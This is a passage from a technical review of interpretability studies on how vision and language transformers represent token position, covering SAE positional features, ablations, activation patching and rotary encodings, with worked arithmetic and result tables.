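|---|---|---|---|
| One that always fires | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Full | None |
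| One for positions 1 and 2, one for 3 and 4 | 10, 10, 01, 01 | Full | First half from second half |
| One for positions 2 and 4, one for 3 and 4 | 00, 10, 01, 11 | Position 1 missing | All four |

In the last set, position 1 is the only position that activates neither unit, so the lack of activation identifies it. The set identifies every position, but it is incomplete if the hidden state also encodes position along another direction, because a probe could still read position from that direction without the two units.

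### A test for each claim

For coverage, let aₖ(p) be unit k's average activation at position p, divided by its highest average at any position. The weakest point of the set is then

C = min over p of [max over k of aₖ(p)].

If C is close to 1, every position strongly activates some unit. If it is close to 0, at least one position barely activates any unit. A unit that always fires also gives a C of 1, so the test is useful only for units that have already passed a screen for position.

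To test resolution, an investigator can train a probe on only the set's activations and measure how often it predicts the exact position. For on-off units whose activations depend only on position, the best possible accuracy is the number of distinct patterns divided by the number of positions. The second set in the table has two patterns for four positions, so a probe can be right at most half the time.

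To test whether the features cover every position, researchers can remove them from the hidden state and train a new probe to predict position from what is left. If the set is complete, the new probe does no better than chance. An old probe could fail just because the altered hidden states differ from those it was trained on.

### Three reports of full coverage

Voita and colleagues plotted the position ranges of the ten strongly oscillatory neurons in the second layer of the smallest OPT model. The ranges look alike except for shifts, which are so regular that the ten neurons together cover all 2,048 positions. Voita and colleagues say none of the ten is redundant, but they don't define or quantify redundancy.

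Their screen scored each neuron separately, so it did not favour neurons that cover positions the others miss. But full coverage is less surprising if the ranges are wide. Ten neurons that each fired at a random half of the positions would all miss a given position with a probability of 1 in 1,024, leaving about two positions uncovered in the whole text. The regular spacing is more informative, because random ranges would not produce it.

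For images, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* adds up the activation maps of all the position detectors found in a supervised ViT. The summed map fills the whole patch grid, which the paper calls "complete coverage". Here too, the screen was applied to each feature separately.

However, a summed map can hide poorly covered patches. Suppose one patch activates a single detector with an average strength of 1, while another activates ten broad detectors with an average strength of 0.1 each. Both sums are 1, so the patches look the same on the map. If each detector's highest average is 1, the test above gives 1 for the first patch and 0.1 for the second. The paper's introduction treats coverage as proved, but its evidence is the summed map, without figures for individual patches. A map that pools detectors from several layers could also look full even if no single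 layer covers the grid.

Coverage can't support the paper's suggestion that the ViT keeps a complete representation of position throughout the network. A layer of broad, overlapping detectors would also cover every position, but it might locate a patch only roughly. In the supervised ViT that Mannes and colleagues probed, exact position is almost unreadable by the last block.

The third and most detailed report, by Mannes and colleagues, describes the bands that nine row features and nine column features form in the supervised ViT. The row bands follow one another down the grid, and the column bands follow one another from left to right.

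### What the selection rule guarantees

Their screen assigns a row feature and a column feature to every position, whatever the dictionary contains. A full grid of assignments is therefore not evidence that the features cover every position, because a dictionary with no positional features would also produce one.

The rule also makes long bands more likely, because it favors features that are active along an entire row or column, and these are likely to win many positions there. But it doesn't favor features that cover adjacent rows. A feature that fires evenly on rows 2 and 9 has the same row selectivity as one that fires evenly on rows 2 and 3. The order of the bands is therefore a real finding, and so is the small number of features. The rule doesn't guarantee high selectivity either. It found only weakly selective features in the base-size naver model, though the SAE is also less reliable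 there.

Mannes and colleagues count the bands only for the supervised model, the tidiest of the four models with learned tables. In the other three, a few features win positions on both axes. Such a feature may mark a corner or a block of patches, which would make it less like a coordinate.

The dictionary may have more than twenty positional features even if the screen selects only twenty, because the screen keeps only the highest-scoring feature at each position. If the dictionary has five features for the top row, four of them may never appear in the results.

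### How finely the units can locate a token

If the nine row bands don't overlap and each spans one or two of the 14 rows, five of them must span two rows and four must span one. The same holds for the columns. Read as on or off, the bands divide the grid into 9 × 9 = 81 cells:

| Type of cell | Number of cells | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| One row by one column | 16 | 16 |
| One by two, or two by one | 40 | 80 |
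| Two by two | 25 | 100 |

A probe that used only these bands could identify the cell but would have to guess the patch within it, so it would find the exact patch at most 81/196, or 41%, of the time. On the model's intact hidden states, the probe is right 99.99% of the time. The extra precision must come from graded activity or from other directions in the hidden state.

Graded activity could add a lot of information about position. Suppose a row feature has an average activation of 1.0 in row 5 and 0.6 in row 6. If its activation varies by only 0.05 from image to image, a probe can easily distinguish the rows, but if it varies by 0.5, the probe will often confuse them. Overlap between bands also helps. If one feature is active on rows 5 and 6 and another on rows 6 and 7, knowing only whether each feature is on or off is enough to distinguish the three rows, because only row 6 activates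 both. A probe trained on the twenty activations alone would show how much information about position they contain, but Mannes and colleagues don't report one.

Similar arithmetic applies to text. A feature that fires over one continuous range of positions creates at most two boundaries where the set of active features changes. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* found about 50 such features in GPT-2 for texts of 128 tokens. They create at most about 100 boundaries, and so about 101 distinct sets of active features, which is too few to separate all 128 positions without also using how strongly the features fire.

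Ten on-off neurons can form at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, so the ten in OPT can't separate 2,048 positions. Neurons that fire in shifted copies of one repeating pattern distinguish far fewer positions. In a hypothetical case where the neurons take turns firing for 50 positions each and the cycle repeats every 500, there are only ten patterns, and positions 10, 510 and 1,010 share one. Any set of units that repeats with a common period has the same ambiguity. In this example, two-sided neurons, which switch once at some cut-off, could show which cycle a token is in, but that would only narrow its position to a stretch of at most 50 tokens.

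### Removing the features a few at a time

Mannes and colleagues removed the selected features from most to least selective, training a new exact-position probe each time. To remove features, they passed the hidden state entering block 2 through the SAE, set those features to zero and used the reconstruction. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated maximum accuracy for a probe that reads nine row bands and nine column bands as on or off, with equal numbers removed from each axis.

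| Features set to zero | Supervised | DINO | AugReg | On-off bands, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 82.1% | 100.0% | 41% |
| 4 | 95.9% | 58.7% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 8 | 60.5% | 28.4% | 64.7% | 18% |
| 12 | 44.0% | 18.2% | 53.7% | 8% |
| 16 | 33.2% | 6.6% | 36.8% | 2% |
| All selected (20, 18 and 20) | 22.9% | 4.3% | 29.3% | 0.5% |

The comparison column falls slowly at first because removing one row band leaves its rows identifiable as the only ones with no active row feature. If a second row band is removed, the rows of the two bands can't be told apart. Removing k ≥ 1 of the nine bands on an axis therefore leaves 10 − k distinct patterns, so removing two from each axis leaves 8 × 8 = 64.

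SAM's probe accuracy falls in a similar way, to 77.5% without seven of its 24 selected features, 27.5% without fourteen and 11.3% with all 24 removed. Removing the same number of random features barely changes accuracy in any of the four models. In the supervised model, for example, accuracy is still 99.1%.

The supervised model's 99.7% is its accuracy on the unedited reconstruction, slightly below the 99.99% on the intact hidden states. In DINO, passing the hidden state through the SAE lowers accuracy more, from 95.9% to 82.1% in this run, though by only about three points in a rerun, so DINO's figures are best compared with its own first row.

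At every step, the supervised model's probe does much better than the on-off bands would allow. Before any removal, the difference could come from graded activity in the selected features. But with all twenty removed from the reconstruction, the probe is still 22.9% accurate, about 45 times chance, so some of the other 3,820 features must also carry position. A linear regression on the same reconstruction still explains 51% of the variation in row and about 72% of the variation in column. Features that scored just below a selected one are obvious candidates, since the screen leaves them in place.

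In the supervised model, probe accuracy drops most between four and eight features, while SSDC drops mostly with the last few. Mannes and colleagues explain that the probe loses precision as soon as some bands disappear, whereas SSDC requires only that near patches be more alike than distant ones. A few surviving bands can maintain enough of that difference.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

The experiment so far discards the SAE's reconstruction error along with the selected features. If P is the set of selected features, zₖ the activation of feature k and dₖ its direction, the edited hidden state is

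x̂ − Σ zₖdₖ, summed over k in P.

Adding the error ε back gives

x − Σ zₖdₖ,

which is the true hidden state without the contributions of the selected features. This is a fairer test of completeness, because with no features removed it gives exactly the intact model. Mannes and colleagues ran both versions on 1,000 images per model:

| Model | Probe, error left out | Probe, error added back | SSDC, intact | SSDC, error added back |
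|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 16.6% | 67.2% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| DINO | 5.9% | 84.4% | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| AugReg | 28.4% | 93.2% | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| SAM | 8.8% | 57.0% | 0.55 | 0.23 |

The supervised model's 16.6% is lower than the 22.9% in the earlier experiment, which used 10,000 images and a different rule for when to stop training the probe. This difference is small compared with the effect of the error. With the error included, a probe finds the exact position of more than half of the patches in every model, and of 93% in AugReg, so the selected features are clearly incomplete.

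As in the earlier example of the fur and top-row features, a small error can contain positional information, such as the difference between two rows in the same band. Suppose the model represents row 5 as (1, 0.1) and row 6 as (1, −0.1), and the dictionary has one feature for both rows, with the direction (1, 0). The feature fires with a strength of 1 in either row, leaving an error of (0, 0.1) for row 5 and (0, −0.1) for row 6. The error is about 1% of the representation's squared length, but the sign of its second coordinate is enough to distinguish the two rows.

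This is only one possible reason the error contains position information, and it can't be the full explanation. In the same runs, the probe reaches at least 96.8% accuracy from the reconstruction alone, so the reconstruction must also contain most of these fine differences. The hidden states appear to contain much of the information twice, once in the features and once in the SAE's error.

The features therefore hold most of the grid-like arrangement, but much less than all of the information that identifies a patch. With the error added back, the normalised SSDC (0 at the floor, 1 in the intact model) is 0.11 in AugReg, 0.13 in DINO, 0.32 in the supervised model and 0.41 in SAM. Mannes and colleagues conclude that the features explain the spatial structure. That fits AugReg and DINO well, but in SAM about two fifths of the structure remains.

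Voita and colleagues didn't test the ten OPT neurons for completeness, and the neurons would probably fail such a test. Setting them to zero would remove their output from the residual stream but leave the position vectors that OPT adds at the input, so a probe could probably still read position.

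## Testing whether a vision transformer uses its positional features

A model can hold information that never affects its output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example in a ViT trained to count black shapes on an empty grid. In the last layers, a probe on a single patch containing a shape can read the total correctly more than 90% of the time. To test whether the model uses the total stored there, they ran it on two images with different totals and copied the patch's hidden state from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. The model's answer didn't change. It takes its answer from the class token, which by then has probably finished collecting information from the patches.

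In the middle layers they found the reverse. Probes recover the total poorly from these patches, but copying one patch from an image with two shapes into an image with one changes the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the patch contains the same shape in both. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts a similar result from 2021, when Elazar and colleagues erased the information a probe had found and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. They found that how well the probe worked did not reliably indicate how much the model needed that information.

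A ViT could likewise represent position without using it. In each ViT with a learned table, Mannes and colleagues found 18 to 24 features that hold most of the grid-like structure at block 2. To test whether the classifier depends on these features, they edited them and measured how often the model still named the right object.

### Four ways to edit a feature

Each edit replaces the activation zₖ of every positional feature with some other value z′ₖ and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone:

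x′ = x + Σ (z′ₖ − zₖ)dₖ, summed over the positional features.

Take a single feature for the top row and look at one patch at the top of the image and one at the bottom. Its activations there are 1.0 and 0.0 in one photograph, and 0.9 and 0.1 in another. The edits change the first photograph as follows:

| Edit | Top patch | Bottom patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 |
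| Replace by the mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swap with the same patch of another image | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Swap with another patch of the same image | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Zeroing the feature removes the position signal, but it also removes activity that later layers normally receive. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for missing parts, warns that zeroing typically puts a network in a state it didn't encounter in training. Replacing the feature with its mean keeps its usual level of activity and removes only the differences between patches.

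The same-patch swap replaces the activations with ones from a different photograph that mark the same position, so it shows how much swapping alone reduces accuracy. The other-patch swap keeps the photograph's own activations but assigns them to the wrong patches. The difference in accuracy between the two swaps therefore shows how much the wrong positions reduce accuracy.

The formula starts from the true hidden state x, so it includes the SAE's reconstruction error. Leaving the error out would make every edit less accurate because the reconstruction is imperfect, which alone lowers accuracy by 1.8 points in the supervised model. More importantly, it would remove the position information in the error, which the edit is not supposed to touch. In the supervised model, zeroing the features lowers accuracy to 61.5% with the error included and to 50.3% without it, so the classifier seems to make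 some use of the position information that the features miss.

### Choosing features to compare against

Randomly drawn features make a poor comparison set because most of them rarely fire. The positional features fire on 14 to 31% of patches, so about three to six in a set of twenty are active on a typical patch. The dictionary's median feature fires on less than 0.5% of patches. Twenty features firing at that rate would average less than one active feature per ten patches, so zeroing them would change almost nothing.

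Mannes and colleagues therefore drew random sets that matched the positional features in firing rate and activation size. Zeroing a matched set leaves SSDC and the exact-position probe's results unchanged, so these features carry little information about position, but it does lower accuracy. Without the SAE's error, the supervised model classifies 79.3% of images correctly before any feature is zeroed, 78.9% after an ordinary random set is zeroed and 73.9% after a matched set is zeroed. Using ordinary random features as the comparison would have overstated the accuracy lost from removing position by five points.

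### The effect on classification

These are the accuracies on ImageNet with the error included. DINO is missing because it has no classification layer.

| Edit at block 2 | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Matched random features zeroed | 76.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% |
| Positional features zeroed | 61.5% | 56.6% | 65.2% |
| Positional features replaced by the mean | 62.8% | 59.8% | 65.1% |
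| Swapped with the same patch of another image | 80.8% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| Swapped with another patch of the same image | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% |

Zeroing the positional features lowers accuracy by 13.9 to 18.7 points more than zeroing matched random ones. The same-patch swap lowers it by at most 0.7 points, and the other-patch swap lowers it by 24.2 to 31.4 points more than the same-patch swap does. These gaps are far larger than the sampling error. For the supervised model, which was tested on 5,000 images, the gap between the two swaps is 24.8 points with a standard error of 0.7. AugReg and SAM were tested on only 1,000 images each, so differences of a point or two between their rows mean little.

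The screen picked the features only by where on the grid they fire, without using the model's predictions, so the features' effect on accuracy is not a result of how they were chosen.

The supervised model correctly classifies one photograph as a coffee pot. Mannes and colleagues edited only the twenty positional features as they entered block 2. When they replaced the activations with those from the same patches of another photograph, the model still classified the image as a coffee pot. When they instead moved the activations between patches of the original photograph, the model classified it as a water jug. A patch showing the spout, for instance, would keep its colours and edges but might now have the row and column features of a corner patch.

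The model may have confused a coffee pot with a water jug because they have similar parts and it lost track of how the parts fit together. But the same swap also changes its answer from chiton, a kind of mollusc, to velvet, which looks more like a fallback on texture. Mannes and colleagues picked these examples from images where the swap changes the answer, so the first 64 test images give a fairer picture. The intact model gets 54 of them right. It still gets all 54 right after the same-patch swap, 39 after zeroing and 35 after the other-patch swap.

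### Removing rows or columns alone

If row and column features are separate, removing one kind should leave the other coordinate readable. Mannes and colleagues tested this by fitting linear regressions for the row and column coordinates before and after zeroing the features for one axis. They measured R² on the SAE's reconstruction.

| Model | Row, all features | Row, row features zeroed | Column, all features | Column, column features zeroed |
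|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.990 | 0.515 | 0.990 | 0.705 |
| DINO | 0.976 | 0.137 | 0.954 | 0.134 |
| AugReg | 0.987 | 0.451 | 0.977 | 0.557 |
| SAM | 0.972 | 0.432 | 0.973 | 0.266 |

On a grid with 14 rows, the supervised model's R² of 0.990 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4 rows, and an R² of 0.515 corresponds to about 2.8 rows. Always guessing the middle of the grid gives an error of 4.0 rows.

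When one coordinate's features are zeroed, the R² for the other coordinate stays at 0.92 or more in all four models. It drops by at most 0.001 in the supervised model and SAM, and the largest drop is 0.055, in DINO. When Mannes and colleagues zeroed both sets of features in the supervised model, the R² for each coordinate fell by as much as it had when they zeroed only that coordinate's features, so neither set seems to back up the other.

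The supervised model loses more of its row coordinate than of its column coordinate, but this may be because the screen caught more of the row features. The results also only show how well a regression can recover the coordinates. Mannes and colleagues don't report classification accuracy with only one axis removed, so it isn't known whether classification depends more on rows than on columns.

### Later blocks don't restore position

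Ten blocks follow the edit at block 2, and any of them could in principle rebuild the removed features. Zeroing the features leaves traces of position in the rest of the hidden state, and a later block could amplify them.

This hardly happens. Without the SAE's error, the accuracy of an exact-position probe on the supervised model falls from 21.5% at block 2 to 3.2% at block 11. In AugReg it falls from 28.4% to 4.1%. SAM stays near 12% throughout, and DINO rises from 3.8% to 5.3%, the largest rise in any of the four models. SSDC doesn't recover either, except partially in DINO with the error included, where it rises from 0.07 to 0.22 by block 6 and then falls again. The intact model has 0.86 at block 6.

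This is probably because a learned table adds position information only at the input. In rotary models, later blocks restore much of the lost position information.

### The first feed-forward layer

Mannes and colleagues also used activation patching to find out which component of the supervised model produces the spatial structure. They ran each image once in normal order and once with its patches shuffled, which lowers SSDC. Then they copied the output of one attention or feed-forward layer from the normal run into the shuffled one. Copying only the output of the feed-forward layer in block 0 restores 80 to 83% of the SSDC lost at the final block. Copying the last attention layer's output restores nearly all the lost accuracy but little of the spatial structure.

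The copied output contains image content as well as position, so they varied its source and measured SSDC after block 4:

| Source of the copied output | SSDC |
|---|---|
| Same image | 0.715 |
| Different image, same positions | 0.732 |
| Average over the dataset | 0.56 |
| Same image, positions shuffled | 0.260 |

They conclude that the restored structure is positional because it remains when they use a different image, which cuts accuracy from 48.3% to 0.6%. But neighbouring patches resemble each other in almost any photograph, so output from a different photograph could also restore structure that comes from content. The dataset average is better evidence, because averaging largely cancels out the content of individual photographs and most of the structure remains.

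Other parts of the model contribute besides the first feed-forward layer. The table already has a grid-like arrangement before that layer runs, and attention in the next block raises SSDC by another 0.22 when the patches are shuffled.

### What the loss of accuracy shows

The other-patch swap may hurt performance because the model needs information about position, and also because the edited hidden states are unlike any that occurred in training. A patch from the top of the image can end up with the positional features of a bottom row, while the rest of its hidden state still marks the top. Even after this swap, a probe can find the patch's true position 50 to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

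*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily edits can produce hidden states that a model wouldn't normally have. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and an experimenter combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, even though each coordinate occurs in natural states. The paper also reports that several common methods, including SAE reconstruction, shift real models' hidden states away from their natural distribution. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, in which case the resulting behaviour reveals little about how the model normally works.

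The same-patch swap is inconclusive. It also creates new combinations, but the change is small and creates no conflict, because positional features take nearly the same values at a given patch in every photograph.

Replacing the features with their mean is more informative, because it removes the position signal without supplying a false one. This lowers accuracy by 18.4 points in the supervised model, 18.8 in AugReg and 15.9 in SAM. Assigning wrong positions instead lowers it by a further 6.7, 6.1 and 15.8 points. So removing the position signal accounts for about three quarters of the swap's accuracy loss in the first two models and half in SAM. Setting the features to zero gives almost the same accuracy as using the mean, which suggests that their overall level of activity matters little.

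But even the mean is an unnatural value, because a row feature is normally strong in its own band and weak elsewhere, and no real photograph produces the feature's average value on every patch. These edits show that the trained classifier depends on the features, but they can't measure how much image classification requires position.

Training a model without position from the start gives a better idea of how much position helps classification. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, trained base-size ViTs on ImageNet and reached 82.8% accuracy with a learned table, 82.7% with fixed sinusoids and 81.2% with no position signal, which is 1.6 points below the learned table. Setting the table to zero in the supervised model that Mannes and colleagues studied lowers its accuracy from 81.2% to 24.9%, a loss of 56 points. The training recipes differ,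 but not by enough to explain this gap. A model trained without position learns other ways to classify images, which a model trained with position can't switch to when its table is set to zero.

This also helps reconcile the new results with older ones. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that ViTs tolerate moderate shuffling of patches, and concluded that position encoding is not absolutely crucial for classification. That is true of the task, but a trained model can still rely on its position table. Thoroughly shuffling the table reduces the supervised model's accuracy to 28.5%, although a probe can still identify every patch.

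Moving every patch's positional features down by one row would help separate the two explanations further. It would give the patches wrong positions but preserve their arrangement, so a model that needs only the arrangement should still perform fairly well. Mannes and colleagues didn't try this.

### Position in two views of a scene

In *Geometry without Position?*, Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) edited the position encodings themselves and looked at hidden states instead of classifications. They studied 14 pretrained vision models with learned, relative or rotary encodings.

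In one experiment, Shi and colleagues cut two overlapping crops from the same image, with one crop shifted sideways by up to three patches. The overlap contains identical pixels in both crops, but the model gives them different positions. With a shift of three patches, the hidden states for the same piece of image had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 in a supervised ViT, 0.67 in CLIP and 0.53 in DINOv2. When the researchers gave matching pixels the same positions, without retraining, the similarities rose to 0.93, 0.87 and 0.58.

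They attribute the whole initial mismatch to position because the overlapping pixels are the same. But attention also brings in information from outside the overlap, where the crops differ, which may be why DINOv2 improves so little after realignment. The improvement after realignment is a better measure of position's effect, but not every model improves. In SigLIP2, another model trained on images and captions, realignment lowers the similarity from 0.69 to 0.62 at a shift of three.

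For a harder test, they used 370 stereo pairs, which show a scene from two slightly different viewpoints. For each place in the left image, they estimated the matching place in the right image from the similarity of the hidden states. The table gives the average error in pixels, on images 448 pixels wide. DINOv3 is the only rotary model in the table.

| Model | Intact | Position removed | Same shuffle in both views | Separate shuffles |
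|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 11.4 | 24.2 | 8.4 | 63.9 |
| DINOv2 | 12.6 | 38.1 | 9.9 | 65.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 11.0 | 39.0 | 8.4 | 65.7 |
| CLIP | 21.4 | 53.8 | 19.2 | 66.8 |
| DINOv3 | 11.7 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

In both shuffling conditions, each image receives an equally unfamiliar arrangement of positions, but matching fails only when the arrangements differ between the views. For models with learned tables, unfamiliarity alone therefore can't explain the failure.

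Shi and colleagues take the results as evidence that consistent positions help a model grasp geometry. Much of the effect has a simpler explanation. Most points in these stereo pairs move less than one patch width, so the same grid position in the other view is close to the right answer. Hidden states that share a position vector will match there whether or not the model represents the scene's geometry. This would also explain why a shared shuffle slightly improves the match. After the shuffle, neighbouring places no longer have similar vectors, so there are fewer near misses.

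The error measure also exaggerates some of the damage. Each estimate is a weighted average over all the places in a row, so it can land far from the true match when many places look moderately similar. In the Segment Anything model, removing position raises the average error from 19.7 to 47.1 pixels, but the single most similar place is correct about as often as before (15.6% after removal, 15.3% before).

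## Locating position in vision transformers with rotary encoding

The edits described so far change positional features in the hidden states. Mannes and colleagues found no features they could edit this way in rotary vision transformers, so they edited the rotations, which are the only position signal these models receive.

### Why the feature search fails

Passing the hidden states of the base-size naver model through an SAE and back raised SSDC (how closely similarity follows nearness on the grid) by up to 0.214, even with no features removed. The same step changed SSDC by only 0.062 and 0.065 in two models with learned tables. The intact naver model has an SSDC of 0.47 at block 4, so distortion on this scale could easily hide the effect of an ablation.

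In DINOv3, the ablation has too small an effect on SSDC. Zeroing 22 features, the largest number tested, lowers SSDC from 0.948 to 0.863, a drop of 9%. The threshold for a usable edit, set beforehand, was a drop of at least 30%.

The screen for row and column features also finds little. The most selective feature across five depths of the naver model scores 3.4, and the most selective at block 4 of DINOv3 scores 1.8. In the models with learned tables, the average selected feature scores higher than either, between 5.2 and 9.8. Mannes and colleagues report the screen for only these two of their four rotary models.

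This result could mean that rotary models have no such features, or that they have some that this SAE and this screen cannot find. Mannes and colleagues state the first as a finding, but they also call the SAE unreliable on rotary models, so their failed search is only weak evidence that the features don't exist.

The screen is designed to find bands, so it also gives low scores to features that change gradually across the image. For example, a feature's activation might rise in equal steps from 0 in the top row to 1 in the bottom row. Its activation would identify every row, but its row selectivity would be only 2, because its most active row averages 1 and the whole grid averages 0.5. A feature that has zero activation in the first seven rows and then rises steadily to 1 scores 3.5. The low scores in the rotary models are therefore compatible with smooth gradients.

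DINOv3 does have gradients of this kind, at least in its output. *What DINO saw* describes a test on 100 microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom that could reveal position. Some individual output coordinates are nearly pure ramps across the image, whatever it shows. In DINOv3, individual coordinates become more positional with depth, whereas DINOv2 starts with positional information spread over many coordinates and later loses some of it. The test used a smaller DINOv3 than the one Mannes and colleagues screened, and the ramps may still be weak at block 4.

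Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, located position in DINOv3 without an SAE. They noticed that a patch on the left of one image tends to match patches on the left of an unrelated image. To isolate the cause, they ran the model on an image of pure noise, found the 500 directions along which its output was strongest, and removed those directions from the output for real images. They tested the change by matching corresponding points, such as the same body part on two animals, between pictures of similar objects. Removing the directions raised the share of correct matches from 59.8% to 66.4% at the loosest of three tolerances. In DINOv2, the share rose only from 66.8% to 67.1%.

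Some of the 500 directions may not carry position, since noise also has texture. But if position is spread over even a fraction of them, it is not surprising that zeroing 22 features had little effect.

These results also suggest that rotary encoding doesn't always keep position out of a model's features. DINOv3's output seems to contain more positional information that interferes with matching than DINOv2's, even though DINOv2 has a learned position table. Cuttano and colleagues suspect the cause is a part of DINOv3's training that keeps the similarities between patches stable. Training probably matters, because *What DINO saw* found much less positional bias in EVA-02, which also uses rotary encoding.

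### Switching off rotations

Setting a rotation plane's angle to zero replaces its rotation with the identity and removes only that plane's position signal. An experimenter can do this for one axis, one head or a range of blocks, and can undo it exactly.

In the earlier example with one row plane and one column plane, two patches two rows and two columns apart have a score of 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. With the row plane off, their score is 1 + 0.54 = 1.54, the same as for two patches in the same row, two columns apart. The head then scores all patches as if they were in the same row.

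Mannes and colleagues switched off all 16 row planes of every head in every block, then did the same with the column planes. The table shows how often probes found the right row or column at block 4, with the patches shuffled (chance is 7.1%).

| Model | Row, intact | Row, row planes off | Row, column planes off | Column, intact | Column, column planes off | Column, row planes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
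| naver, base | 65.5% | 7.8% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 7.8% | 63.4% |
| naver, small | 36.0% | 7.8% | 31.0% | 50.2% | 7.9% | 49.7% |
| reg1-gap | 69.7% | 7.8% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 7.6% | 69.8% |
| DINOv3 | 75.4% | 8.2% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 8.3% | 70.3% |

Removing one axis's rotation planes reduces the probe's accuracy for that axis almost to chance and leaves accuracy for the other mostly intact. The separation is cleaner than with the SAE features in models with learned tables, where a regression could still recover part of the coordinate. With all planes removed, both probes are 7.5 to 8.1% accurate and SSDC is at most 0.018, which confirms that the rotations are the only source of position.

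The clearest exception is DINOv3, where removing the row planes also lowers the column probe's score by 7 points. Mannes and colleagues attribute this to how the model divides its planes between the axes. Removing the column planes lowers the row probe's score by 5 points in the small naver model but raises it in the other three models. The score may rise because attention that cannot distinguish columns mixes information along whole rows, which would make the row signal more consistent.

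As a control, they switched off 16 planes chosen at random. In the base naver model, the row and column probes fell to 40.5% and 42.0%, both above chance. In DINOv3, the probes ended at 41.2% and 85.0%. The control used only one random draw in each of the two models, and the random planes did not have the same mix of rotation speeds as the row or column planes. Even so, it shows that the number of missing planes alone does not explain why one coordinate disappears.

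The control also shows that a larger drop in SSDC doesn't always mean that more positional information is gone. In the base naver model, removing the random set lowers SSDC to 0.050, compared with 0.159 for the row planes and 0.234 for the column planes. Yet only removing the random set leaves both coordinates partly readable.

Shuffling the rotations is harder to interpret than switching them off. In the stereo test by Shi and colleagues, models with learned tables could still match two views of a scene when both views had the same shuffled positions. The rotary models DINOv3 and MLCD could not, and MLCD's average error rose from 23.3 to 59.4 pixels. Some damage is expected, because a shuffle scrambles the offsets that rotary attention depends on. But the two views are nearly identical images, so the same network with the same shuffled angles should still produce similar hidden states at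 the same place. Instead, both models did no better than when each view had a different shuffle. One possible explanation is that, for the rotary models, the two views had different shuffles in both conditions.

### How offsets give absolute position

Rotary encoding gives attention only the offset between two patches, but the probes recover each patch's absolute row and column, so something must serve as a fixed reference point.

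The edge of the image is one candidate, because a patch in the leftmost column has no neighbour to its left. For example, a head might give the patch immediately to the left a weight of 8 and every other token a weight of 1, before the softmax normalises them. In a row of five patches plus a class token, the middle patch's weights add up to 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, so it gives the class token 1/13, or 8%, of its attention. The leftmost patch's weights add up to 5 + 1 = 6, so it gives the class token 17%. The leftmost patch therefore takes in about twice as much from the class token, which marks it as an edge patch. In the next layer, a similar head can pass a weaker version of that mark to the second patch, and so on inwards.

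The example needs the class token if all the patches look the same. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, proved that if a transformer's attention uses only relative positions and all its input tokens are identical, its outputs are identical too, however many layers it has. The softmax weights always sum to 1, so a weighted average of identical values is that same value. The edge can therefore affect the outputs only if the patches differ from one another or there is at least one token of another kind. The patches of a photograph normally differ, even after shuffling.

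Convolutional networks, the standard image models before ViTs, provide a precedent. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) found that they encode a surprising amount of information about absolute position, even though they work by sliding small filters across the image. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), traced this information to the zeros that the networks add around the image so that filters can run over the edge. Without this padding, the networks did not encode position.

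Mannes and colleagues tested the idea in ViTs by comparing the probes' accuracy at different distances from the edge. At block 4 of the four rotary models, the probes are right 95 to 100% of the time for patches in an edge row or column, and accuracy falls steadily to between 14 and 56% in the middle.

Part of this gap would arise in any model, because a probe can confuse the top row with neighbours on only one side. But if the errors were equally large everywhere, 95% accuracy at the edge would imply about 90% in the middle. The rest of the gap must arise because the hidden states encode position more precisely near the edge. Separate edge and middle accuracies for models with learned tables would show how much of this difference is specific to rotary encoding, but Mannes and colleagues don't report them.

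*AutoRASOR* (2026), a paper on an automated electron microscope operator, reports a related pattern in DINOv3. Averaged over 45 microscope images, the hidden states of patches near the edge resemble those of the edge patches, and the hidden states of patches near the centre resemble that of the central patch. Both patterns get stronger in later layers. The images' content has no preferred location, so it is unlikely to explain the patterns, though they don't show that the signal originates at the edge.

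### The class and register tokens

In rotary ViTs, the tokens that don't correspond to any patch are a second possible reference point. These include the class token and, in some models, registers, which are extra tokens the network can use as working space. The model does not rotate their queries and keys. When a patch attends to one of them, only the patch's query is rotated, so the score depends on the patch's absolute position.

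For example, let a patch's query and the class token's key both be (1, 0) before rotation, and let the row plane turn 0.5 radians per row. The patch's score with the class token is 1 in row 0, cos(1.0) = 0.54 in row 2 and cos(2.0) = −0.42 in row 4. The class token behaves like a patch fixed where the angle is zero, which is the centre of the image in DINOv3 because its coordinates run from −1 to 1.

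Mannes and colleagues blocked all attention from patches to these tokens, in every block:

| Model | Accuracy | Exact-position probe, block 4 | SSDC, block 4 | SSDC, block 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naver, base | 84.6% → 82.8% | 28.4% → 11.5% | 0.47 → 0.26 | 0.40 → 0.38 |
| naver, small | 81.3% → 73.3% | 15.6% → 7.2% | 0.37 → 0.25 | 0.36 → 0.42 |
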